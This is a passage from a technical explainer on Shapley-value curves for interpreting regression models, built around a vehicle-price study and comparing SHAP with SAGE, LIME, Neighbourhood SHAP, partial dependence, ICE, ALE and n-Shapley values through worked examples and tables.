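That assumption is a plausible cause, since heavier vehicles usually have more powerful engines. But the two lines also came from different regression methods, boosted trees and a local linear smoother, which can fit the same data differently. To isolate the effect of the independence assumption, an analyst could calculate both conditional and marginal curves from one fitted regression and compare them on the same slice.

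The smooth line through the SHAP values has no confidence interval. Plotting software can add a shaded band, but an ordinary band is calculated as if the SHAP values were observed data, so it would reflect their scatter around the line and leave out the error in the fitted model.

### Cumulative curves

A slice shows the contribution of one input. To show how all the contributions combine into a price, Miftachov and colleagues add them one at a time:

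1. Start with a flat line at the average price, Ȳ.
2. Add the horsepower curve, giving Ȳ + φ̂_1(x).
3. Add the weight curve, giving Ȳ + φ̂_1(x) + φ̂_2(x).
4. Add the length curve. The result is the full estimate m̂(x).

At each step, green shading between the old and new lines shows where the price rises, and red shading shows where it falls. For the powerful new car in the ten-car example, the line would rise from 10 to 16 when the engine's contribution is added, and then to 20 when the car's age is added.

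The order of the steps affects where each coloured area appears but not its height, because each contribution is already an average over all orders. For example, weight's contribution is the same whether it comes second or third.

The researchers drew these cumulative curves three times, with a different input on the horizontal axis each time:

| Input on the axis | Fixed values | Main result |
|---|---|---|
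| Horsepower | 3,500 pounds, 190 inches | Horsepower contributes a lot, while weight and length add very little |
| Weight | 250 horsepower, 190 inches | Adding weight and length changes the price mainly for very light and very heavy vehicles |
| Length | 250 horsepower, 3,500 pounds | None of the inputs adds much to the price |

They propose using these plots to check informally whether the price function is additive. If it were, and the inputs were independent, they would expect large coloured areas for the input on the axis and almost none for the others.

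The second part of this expectation is wrong in general. In an additive model with independent inputs, weight contributes g_2(x_2), which is constant on a plot against horsepower because weight is fixed, but need not be zero. Suppose each pound adds $5 to the price and the average weight is 4,233 pounds, as in these data. A weight of 3,500 pounds then contributes 5 × (3,500 − 4,233), or about −$3,700, at every level of horsepower, and the plot would show a red band of constant height. A reader checking for additivity should therefore look for bands of constant height, which appear only if the inputs are independent.

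The lack of a coloured area doesn't rule out an interaction either. In the example m(x) = x_1x_2, both contributions are zero everywhere on the slice at x_2 = 0, although the function consists entirely of an interaction. Similarly, the interaction between horsepower and weight may be small near 3,500 pounds, which could help explain why weight adds so little on the horsepower plot even though the surface plot shows the contribution of horsepower changing with weight.

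### Zero, intervals and bandwidth

As in the threshold example, a height of zero on these plots means no departure from the average outcome. Changing the input may still have an effect.

With independent inputs, every slice averages to zero over the distribution of the input on its axis, so a continuous slice must reach zero somewhere. Confidence intervals near that point will usually include zero, even if the input has a strong effect throughout its range. A "non-significant" section in the middle of a plot may therefore just be where the curve changes sign.

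At the ends of a plot, where data are scarce, a wide interval is a more likely reason. With the same noise and bandwidth, an interval is twice as wide where the data are a quarter as dense. Noise can widen it further. Miftachov and colleagues point out that a vehicle of more than 5,500 pounds may be a Nissan NV cargo van or a Cadillac Escalade, a luxury SUV. Horsepower, weight and length don't measure luxury, so much of the price difference between the two counts as noise.

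The bandwidth also affects the shape of the curves. In the vehicle study, the researchers chose it partly to fit the data and partly to get smooth, easily interpreted curves. Suppose prices rise and fall with weight in a wave that repeats every 1,000 pounds. In a regression on weight alone, with evenly spread data and a normal kernel, a bandwidth of 100 pounds preserves about 82% of the wave's height, while a bandwidth of 300 pounds preserves only 17%. Before interpreting a feature such as the level section at 4,000 pounds, an analyst should check that it also appears with somewhat narrower and wider bandwidths.

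### Fixed values and missing combinations

The fixed values determine which vehicles a slice describes. The 2024 revision says that the other inputs are at their medians, but the captions give 190 horsepower, 3,500 pounds and 190 inches. Only the length is close to its pooled median. Horsepower and weight are closer to their lower quartiles, so the slices describe a lighter and less powerful vehicle than the typical one. The 2023 preprint more accurately describes the fixed values as either in a dense area of the data or at the median.

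A slice that holds the other inputs fixed can also pass through combinations that don't exist. The length slice extends to vehicles far longer than 230 inches that weigh only 3,500 pounds, but vehicles of that length are mostly large pickups and vans, which weigh much more. The heavy end of the weight slice covers vehicles of more than 5,500 pounds with 190 horsepower, but the Nissan van and the Escalade both have more than 250 horsepower.

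The estimate there still uses some relevant data, because the regression on weight alone includes heavy vehicles with any engine. But the full regression, which has a coefficient of one third in the formula, needs vehicles that are similar in all three inputs. If there are none, its value depends on the bandwidth and on how the local plane extends beyond the data. The theory behind the confidence intervals assumes a positive density at the point, so it doesn't cover combinations that never occur.

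A fitted model returns a prediction for any combination of input values, so its slices can look as smooth outside the data as inside it. Herbinger and colleagues warn that effect plots based on unrealistic combinations can be inaccurate, especially for flexible models such as neural networks. A SHAP dependence plot shows points only for real cases, but marginal SHAP values are still calculated using unrealistic combinations.

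An analyst can avoid drawing a slice too far by counting the observations within a bandwidth of each point on every input at once, and ending the line where the count becomes too small. Counting by weight alone would not be enough, because the data contain many heavy vehicles but few, if any, with such a small engine.

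## How the curves differ from local explanations and other effect plots

Researchers usually call an explanation "local" if it concerns one case and "global" if it concerns a whole model or population. Each value of a Shapley curve concerns a single point x, but the curve covers the whole support of the inputs. Miftachov and colleagues call the curve a local measure because an input's contribution can change from point to point.

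Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, use a stricter test that leads to the same label. They call a description global if each of its terms depends only on the inputs it describes. The main effect f_1(x_1) meets this test because any two cars with the same engine have the same main effect for the engine, but the Shapley curve φ_1(x) does not, because it also depends on the car's age. They have a separate category for methods that give each input one number for the whole population.

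### Single-number scores

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, is a score of this kind. Its payoff for a subset s is the amount by which knowing those inputs reduces the model's expected loss:

v(s) = E[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_s(X_s), Y)]

Here ℓ is a loss such as squared error, f_s is the average prediction given the inputs in s, and f_∅ is the overall average prediction. Shapley's formula then divides the total reduction among the inputs.

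Suppose a model predicts the prices in the ten-car table and every car sells for exactly its predicted price. With squared error, the SAGE scores are then the shares of variance from Gnasso's method, 8.93 for the engine and 6.07 for age. Covert and colleagues show that each score is also an average over individual cases, which for the engine are:

| Car | Share of cars | Engine's contribution to reducing the squared error | Engine's Shapley curve |
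|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful, new | 0.1 | 64 | 6 |
| Powerful, old | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Weak, new | 0.4 | 0.53 | −1.86 |
| Weak, old | 0.3 | 7.39 | −1.86 |

Ten percent of the cars account for 72% of the engine's score, which you can't see from the score alone. The score also doesn't show whether knowing the engine raises or lowers the expected price, because it can reduce the error either way.

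SAGE measures whether using an input makes the predictions more accurate, which a fitted model's Shapley curve does not. If a model relies heavily on a corrupted input, that input can have a large Shapley curve and a low or negative SAGE score. However, an analyst can't decide which inputs to keep from SAGE scores alone. With conditional averaging, two identical inputs receive equal scores, although dropping one would lose no information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats choosing inputs as a separate problem.

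### Explanations of one case

For a single case, SHAP returns the heights of the fitted model's Shapley curves at that point.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in 2016, instead returns a simple model that imitates the original one near the case. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, describe the usual version, which works in three steps:

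1. Make many copies of the case with altered inputs, and get the model's prediction for each.
2. Fit a linear regression to these predictions, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the case.
3. Report the slopes β_j of this regression.

To turn a slope into a contribution, Selbæk and Hammer multiply it by the input's distance from its mean, giving β_j(x_j − x̄_j). In a linear model with exact slopes, this equals the marginal Shapley value. In other models the two can differ a lot. In the threshold example, suppose that a case with x_1 = 5 and all its altered copies are below the threshold. LIME then finds a slope of 3 for input 1 and 0 for input 2, so the contributions are 3 × (5 − 3) = 6 and 0. The Shapley values are 5 and 4, which sum to 9, the prediction's distance from the average. LIME misses the contribution of input 2 because none of the altered copies cross the threshold.

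SHAP has the opposite limitation, since it compares every case with the whole population. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a function that equals 2x_2² when x_1 is positive and −x_2² otherwise. If the inputs are independent and standard normal and x_2 = 2, the SHAP value of input 1 is 3.75 at every positive x_1 and −3.75 at every negative one. It doesn't depend on how close x_1 is to the boundary, where a small change would flip the sign of the prediction. LIME's attribution was also constant on each side. The version of LIME described in the paper gives more weight to copies with fewer replaced inputs, but ignores how far the replacement values are from the originals.

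Their alternative, Neighbourhood SHAP, compares a case with similar cases. It estimates the payoff of a subset s by a weighted average:

v(s) = Σ_i w_i f(x_s, x_{−s}^{(i)}) / Σ_i w_i, with w_i = exp(−D_i²/σ²)

Here x_{−s}^{(i)} contains the values of the unknown inputs in case i, D_i is their distance from the values in x, and σ is a bandwidth. With σ = 1, the contribution of input 1 in the example falls from 4.2 at x_1 = 0.1 to 0.1 at x_1 = 2.

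Neighbourhood SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average in the neighbourhood. They help explain why a sports car costs more than other sports cars, whereas ordinary SHAP values explain why it costs more than the average car. Neighbourhood SHAP values approach ordinary ones as σ grows and zero as it shrinks. Computing them also involves fewer unrealistic combinations of inputs. In tests on real data, classifiers trained to tell recombined cases from real ones did significantly worse when the neighbourhood was small.

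A very local linear approximation can also be misleading. In the same example, it gave input 2 a positive attribution for some values of x_1 just below zero, although input 2 lowers the prediction whenever x_1 is negative.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also study Smoothed SHAP, which averages the SHAP values of nearby cases. It smooths attributions that have already been computed, whereas Miftachov and colleagues smooth noisy outcomes to estimate an unknown function. Averaging attributions can help when an input is imprecise, such as a person's weight measured on an unreliable scale. A wider bandwidth makes the explanation more stable but less accurate about the model's behaviour at x.

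### Partial dependence, ICE and ALE

Effect plots show how a model's prediction varies with one input. For a fitted model f, three common ones are:

- Individual conditional expectation (ICE), with one curve per case: ICE_i(x_j) = f(x_j, x_{−j}^{(i)})
- Partial dependence (PD), the average of the ICE curves: PD_j(x_j) = E[f(x_j, X_{−j})]
- Accumulated local effects (ALE): ALE_j(x_j) = ∫_{z_0}^{x_j} E[∂f(X)/∂x_j | X_j = z] dz − c

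In the ALE formula, z_0 is a value near the bottom of the input's range, and the constant c makes the curve average zero.

Partial dependence is the marginal payoff of a single input, so it is one of the terms in the formula for a marginal Shapley value. If the inputs are independent, the averaged Shapley curve is the main effect, which is partial dependence shifted to average zero:

E[φ_j(x_j, X_{−j})] = PD_j(x_j) − E[f(X)]

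In the threshold example, half of the population is on each side of the threshold, so 2.5(x_1 − 3) and 1.5(x_1 − 3) have equal weight and average to 2(x_1 − 3). Partial dependence is 2x_1, and subtracting the overall mean of 6 gives the same line.

Both averages can hide a strong effect. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated 1,000 observations from

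Y = 0.2X_1 − 5X_2 + 10X_2·I(X_3 ≥ 0) + noise

with independent inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The partial dependence of a boosted-trees model on X_2 was nearly flat. The ICE plot showed two groups of lines, one rising and one falling, depending on X_3. Shapley slices of the true function would show the same split, but with slopes of 2.5 and −2.5 instead of 5 and −5.

Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in a random forest's predictions of house prices around Boston. The average age of an area's homes had almost no effect in the partial dependence plot. In the ICE plot, predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few. But ICE curves cover one another when there are thousands of cases, as *VINE* (2019) points out. Shifting all the curves to start from the same height makes differences in shape easier to see.

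### Why a Shapley slope is not the effect of changing an input

With two independent inputs, the Shapley formula can be written as

φ_1(x) = ½ [PD_1(x_1) − E f(X)] + ½ [f(x_1, x_2) − E f(X_1, x_2)]

The first bracket is centred partial dependence. The second is the ICE curve for a case with this x_2, shifted to average zero over x_1. A Shapley slice is therefore exactly halfway between the two, which explains its slopes in the threshold example:

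| Plot | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ICE curve (the prediction itself) | 3 | 1 |
| Shapley slice | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Partial dependence, ALE or averaged Shapley curve | 2 | 2 |

If x_1 rises from 5 to 6 below the threshold, the prediction rises by 3, from 15 to 18, but the contribution of input 1 rises by only 2.5, from 5 to 7.5. The remaining 0.5 appears in the curve of input 2, which rises from 4 to 4.5 although x_2 has not changed. To find the effect of a change on the prediction, a user can read the ICE curve or add up the changes in all the Shapley curves.

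The same pattern holds with more inputs, if they are independent. A centred ICE curve includes in full every effect that involves input j, the Shapley curve includes each of these effects divided by the number of inputs in it, and partial dependence includes only the main effect of j. *SAILS* (Heiß et al., 2026) notes that centred ICE curves and Shapley values both leave out effects that do not involve the input of interest, as do the local effects that ALE averages.

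### What correlation does to each plot

Partial dependence is a marginal average, so it can use combinations of inputs that never occur. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) gives an example with 200 observations that lie close to the line x_2 = x_1. Calculating partial dependence at x_1 = 0.3 requires predictions across the whole range of x_2, although the observations with x_1 near 0.3 all have x_2 near 0.3 too.

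One remedy is to average the predictions only over cases with similar x_j, which gives E[f(X) | X_j = x_j]. Apley calls this the marginal plot, or M plot. It is the conditional payoff of a single input in the Shapley formula, but it attributes to x_j the effects of everything correlated with it.

ALE plots avoid both problems by averaging changes in the prediction instead of its level. The calculation has four steps:

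1. Divide the range of x_j into intervals that hold about the same number of cases.
2. For each case, subtract the prediction with x_j at the bottom of its interval from the prediction with x_j at the top, keeping the case's other inputs as they are.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve to average zero.

This needs only two predictions per case. For 2,000 cases that means 4,000 predictions, while partial dependence at 25 values of x_j needs 50,000.

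Two functions of standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.8 show how the plots differ. All the curves in the table are for input 1 and average zero:

| Curve | 2x_1 + 3x_2 | x_1x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 2x_1 | 0 |
| ALE | 2x_1 | 0.4(x_1² − 1) |
| M plot | 4.4x_1 | 0.8(x_1² − 1) |
| Marginal Shapley curve, averaged over cases with the same x_1 | 2x_1 | 0.4(x_1² − 1) |
| Conditional Shapley curve, averaged over cases with the same x_1 | 2.56x_1 | 0.54(x_1² − 1) |

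For the linear function, partial dependence and ALE both recover the coefficient of 2. The M plot adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for the correlated input, and the conditional Shapley curve includes less of this indirect contribution.

For the product, the ALE curve is U-shaped because x_2 tends to have the same sign as x_1. Each local slope describes the cases near that value of x_1, but the whole curve may not describe any one case. From x_1 = −1 to x_1 = 1, the curve falls and then rises back to the same height, but for a case with x_2 = 1, the same change raises the prediction by 2.

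### Showing interactions separately

A Shapley curve combines an input's main effect with its shares of interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg separate the two with n-Shapley values, which assign a number to every group of up to n inputs. These are ordinary Shapley values when n = 1, and they give every main effect and interaction its own value when n equals the number of inputs. In the threshold example, using n = 2 splits the Shapley values of 5 and 4 into main effects of 4 and 3 and an interaction of 2.

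For intermediate n, such as n = 2 with three inputs, n-Shapley values spread any three-way interaction over the smaller groups. Each pair gets half of the interaction and each single input's value loses a sixth of it, so the single-input values are no longer pure main effects. With marginal averaging, n-Shapley values recover the separate terms exactly if the function has no interactions among more than n inputs.

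Bordt and von Luxburg applied the method to a nearest-neighbour model that predicts income from ten inputs. In the ordinary SHAP plot for age, the points scattered widely, but the scatter shrank as n increased, and at n = 10 the points formed a single curve. High-order interactions are hard to estimate, however. In tests on artificial checkerboard patterns, large samples measured a three-way interaction precisely. A seven-way interaction was detectable, but measuring it precisely would have taken too many samples to be practical, and small samples produced spurious lower-order effects.

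Hiabu and colleagues start from the functional ANOVA decomposition, applying its formula to marginal payoffs whether or not the inputs are correlated. The main effects are then the centred partial dependence curves. Splitting each interaction equally among its inputs and adding the shares to their main effects gives the marginal Shapley curves.

They use the function m(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2, with standardised inputs and a correlation of 0.3, to argue that SHAP values alone can mislead. At x_1 = 1 and x_2 = −0.7, the marginal SHAP value of input 1 is zero because its main effect, 0.4, cancels its half of the interaction, −0.4. The decomposition shows both terms. The whole curve also shows that input 1 matters, since its slice at x_2 = −0.7 is 0.3x_1 − 0.3, a sloping line that crosses zero at x_1 = 1.

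In their decomposition of a boosted-trees model of bicycle rentals, whether a day was a working day had no main effect but interacted strongly with the hour, since people rented more bicycles in the morning on working days and fewer around noon and at night. A three-way term showed that hour and temperature interacted more strongly on non-working days.

This detail requires more terms. Three inputs have three Shapley curves but seven main effects and interactions, and ten inputs have ten curves but 1,023 main effects and interactions. The method of Hiabu and colleagues is practical for models that are sums of parts with few inputs each, such as shallow trees. For other models, an analyst may have to compute only the main effects and pairwise interactions, which is still 55 terms for ten inputs.

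### Comparisons on data

Selbæk and Hammer compared partial dependence, ALE, SHAP and LIME by testing how well each could reproduce a model's predictions. They reduced every explanation to one curve per input. For SHAP and LIME, they averaged the attributions of training cases within each of 20 ranges of the input's values. They then predicted new cases by adding up the heights of the curves. The study used 13 real datasets, 9 artificial designs and four types of model, with 20 random splits of the data.

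The table shows the average share of the variance in the models' predictions (R²) that the curves reproduced on the real datasets. The second column allows a regression to rescale each curve first:

| Method | Curves as drawn | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets. It was slightly worse on all five artificial designs with independent inputs, by 0.005 on average. Selbæk and Hammer prove that the sum of centred partial dependence curves is the best additive approximation when the inputs are independent, so no other method could do better on those designs except by chance.

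Correlation can reverse the order, as it does for the product x_1x_2. At a correlation of 0.8, the partial dependence curves are flat and reproduce none of the product's variance, while the averaged marginal Shapley curves, 0.4(x_1² − 1) and 0.4(x_2² − 1), together reproduce 92% of it. ALE does equally well here, although it had no clear advantage over partial dependence on the real data.

SHAP's lead fell from 0.096 to 0.018 after rescaling, so the methods' curves probably differed more in scale than in shape. LIME gained most from rescaling because its local regressions shrink the slopes towards zero. In an artificial design with a correlation of 0.85, partial dependence curves reproduced 0.905 of the variance for random forests but only 0.541 for neural networks. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that this is because neural networks extrapolate more wildly to combinations of inputs outside the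 data, but they did not test this.

The ranking applies only to averaged curves. A Shapley surface or a set of slices contains interactions that averaging removes, and this test doesn't measure how useful those interactions are.

Partial dependence and ALE can also describe the true regression function, but their estimates then contain errors. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) separates errors due to the fitted model from errors due to averaging over a limited sample. For centred partial dependence, the variance from averaging shrinks like 1/n, where n is the sample size, and vanishes if the input has no interactions in the model. In the paper's simulations, averaging over the training data instead of new data caused negligible bias. Sample size mattered more, especially for ALE.

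### Choosing a tool

Which plot to use depends on the question and on how strongly the inputs are correlated. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends partial dependence and ICE plots for independent inputs, and ALE for correlated ones. An ICE curve can still be reliable with correlated inputs if the analyst draws it only over values that are realistic for that case.

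| Question | Suitable tool |
|---|---|
| How much does each input improve the model's accuracy overall? | SAGE |
| Why does this prediction differ from the average? | SHAP values |
| Why does it differ from the predictions for similar cases? | Neighbourhood SHAP |
| What would the model predict if one entry changed? | ICE curve for that case |
| How does the average prediction vary with one input? | Partial dependence, or ALE if the inputs are strongly correlated |
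| Which inputs act together? | n-Shapley values or a functional decomposition |
| How does an input's contribution to the true average outcome vary across the population? | Population Shapley curve, with confidence intervals |
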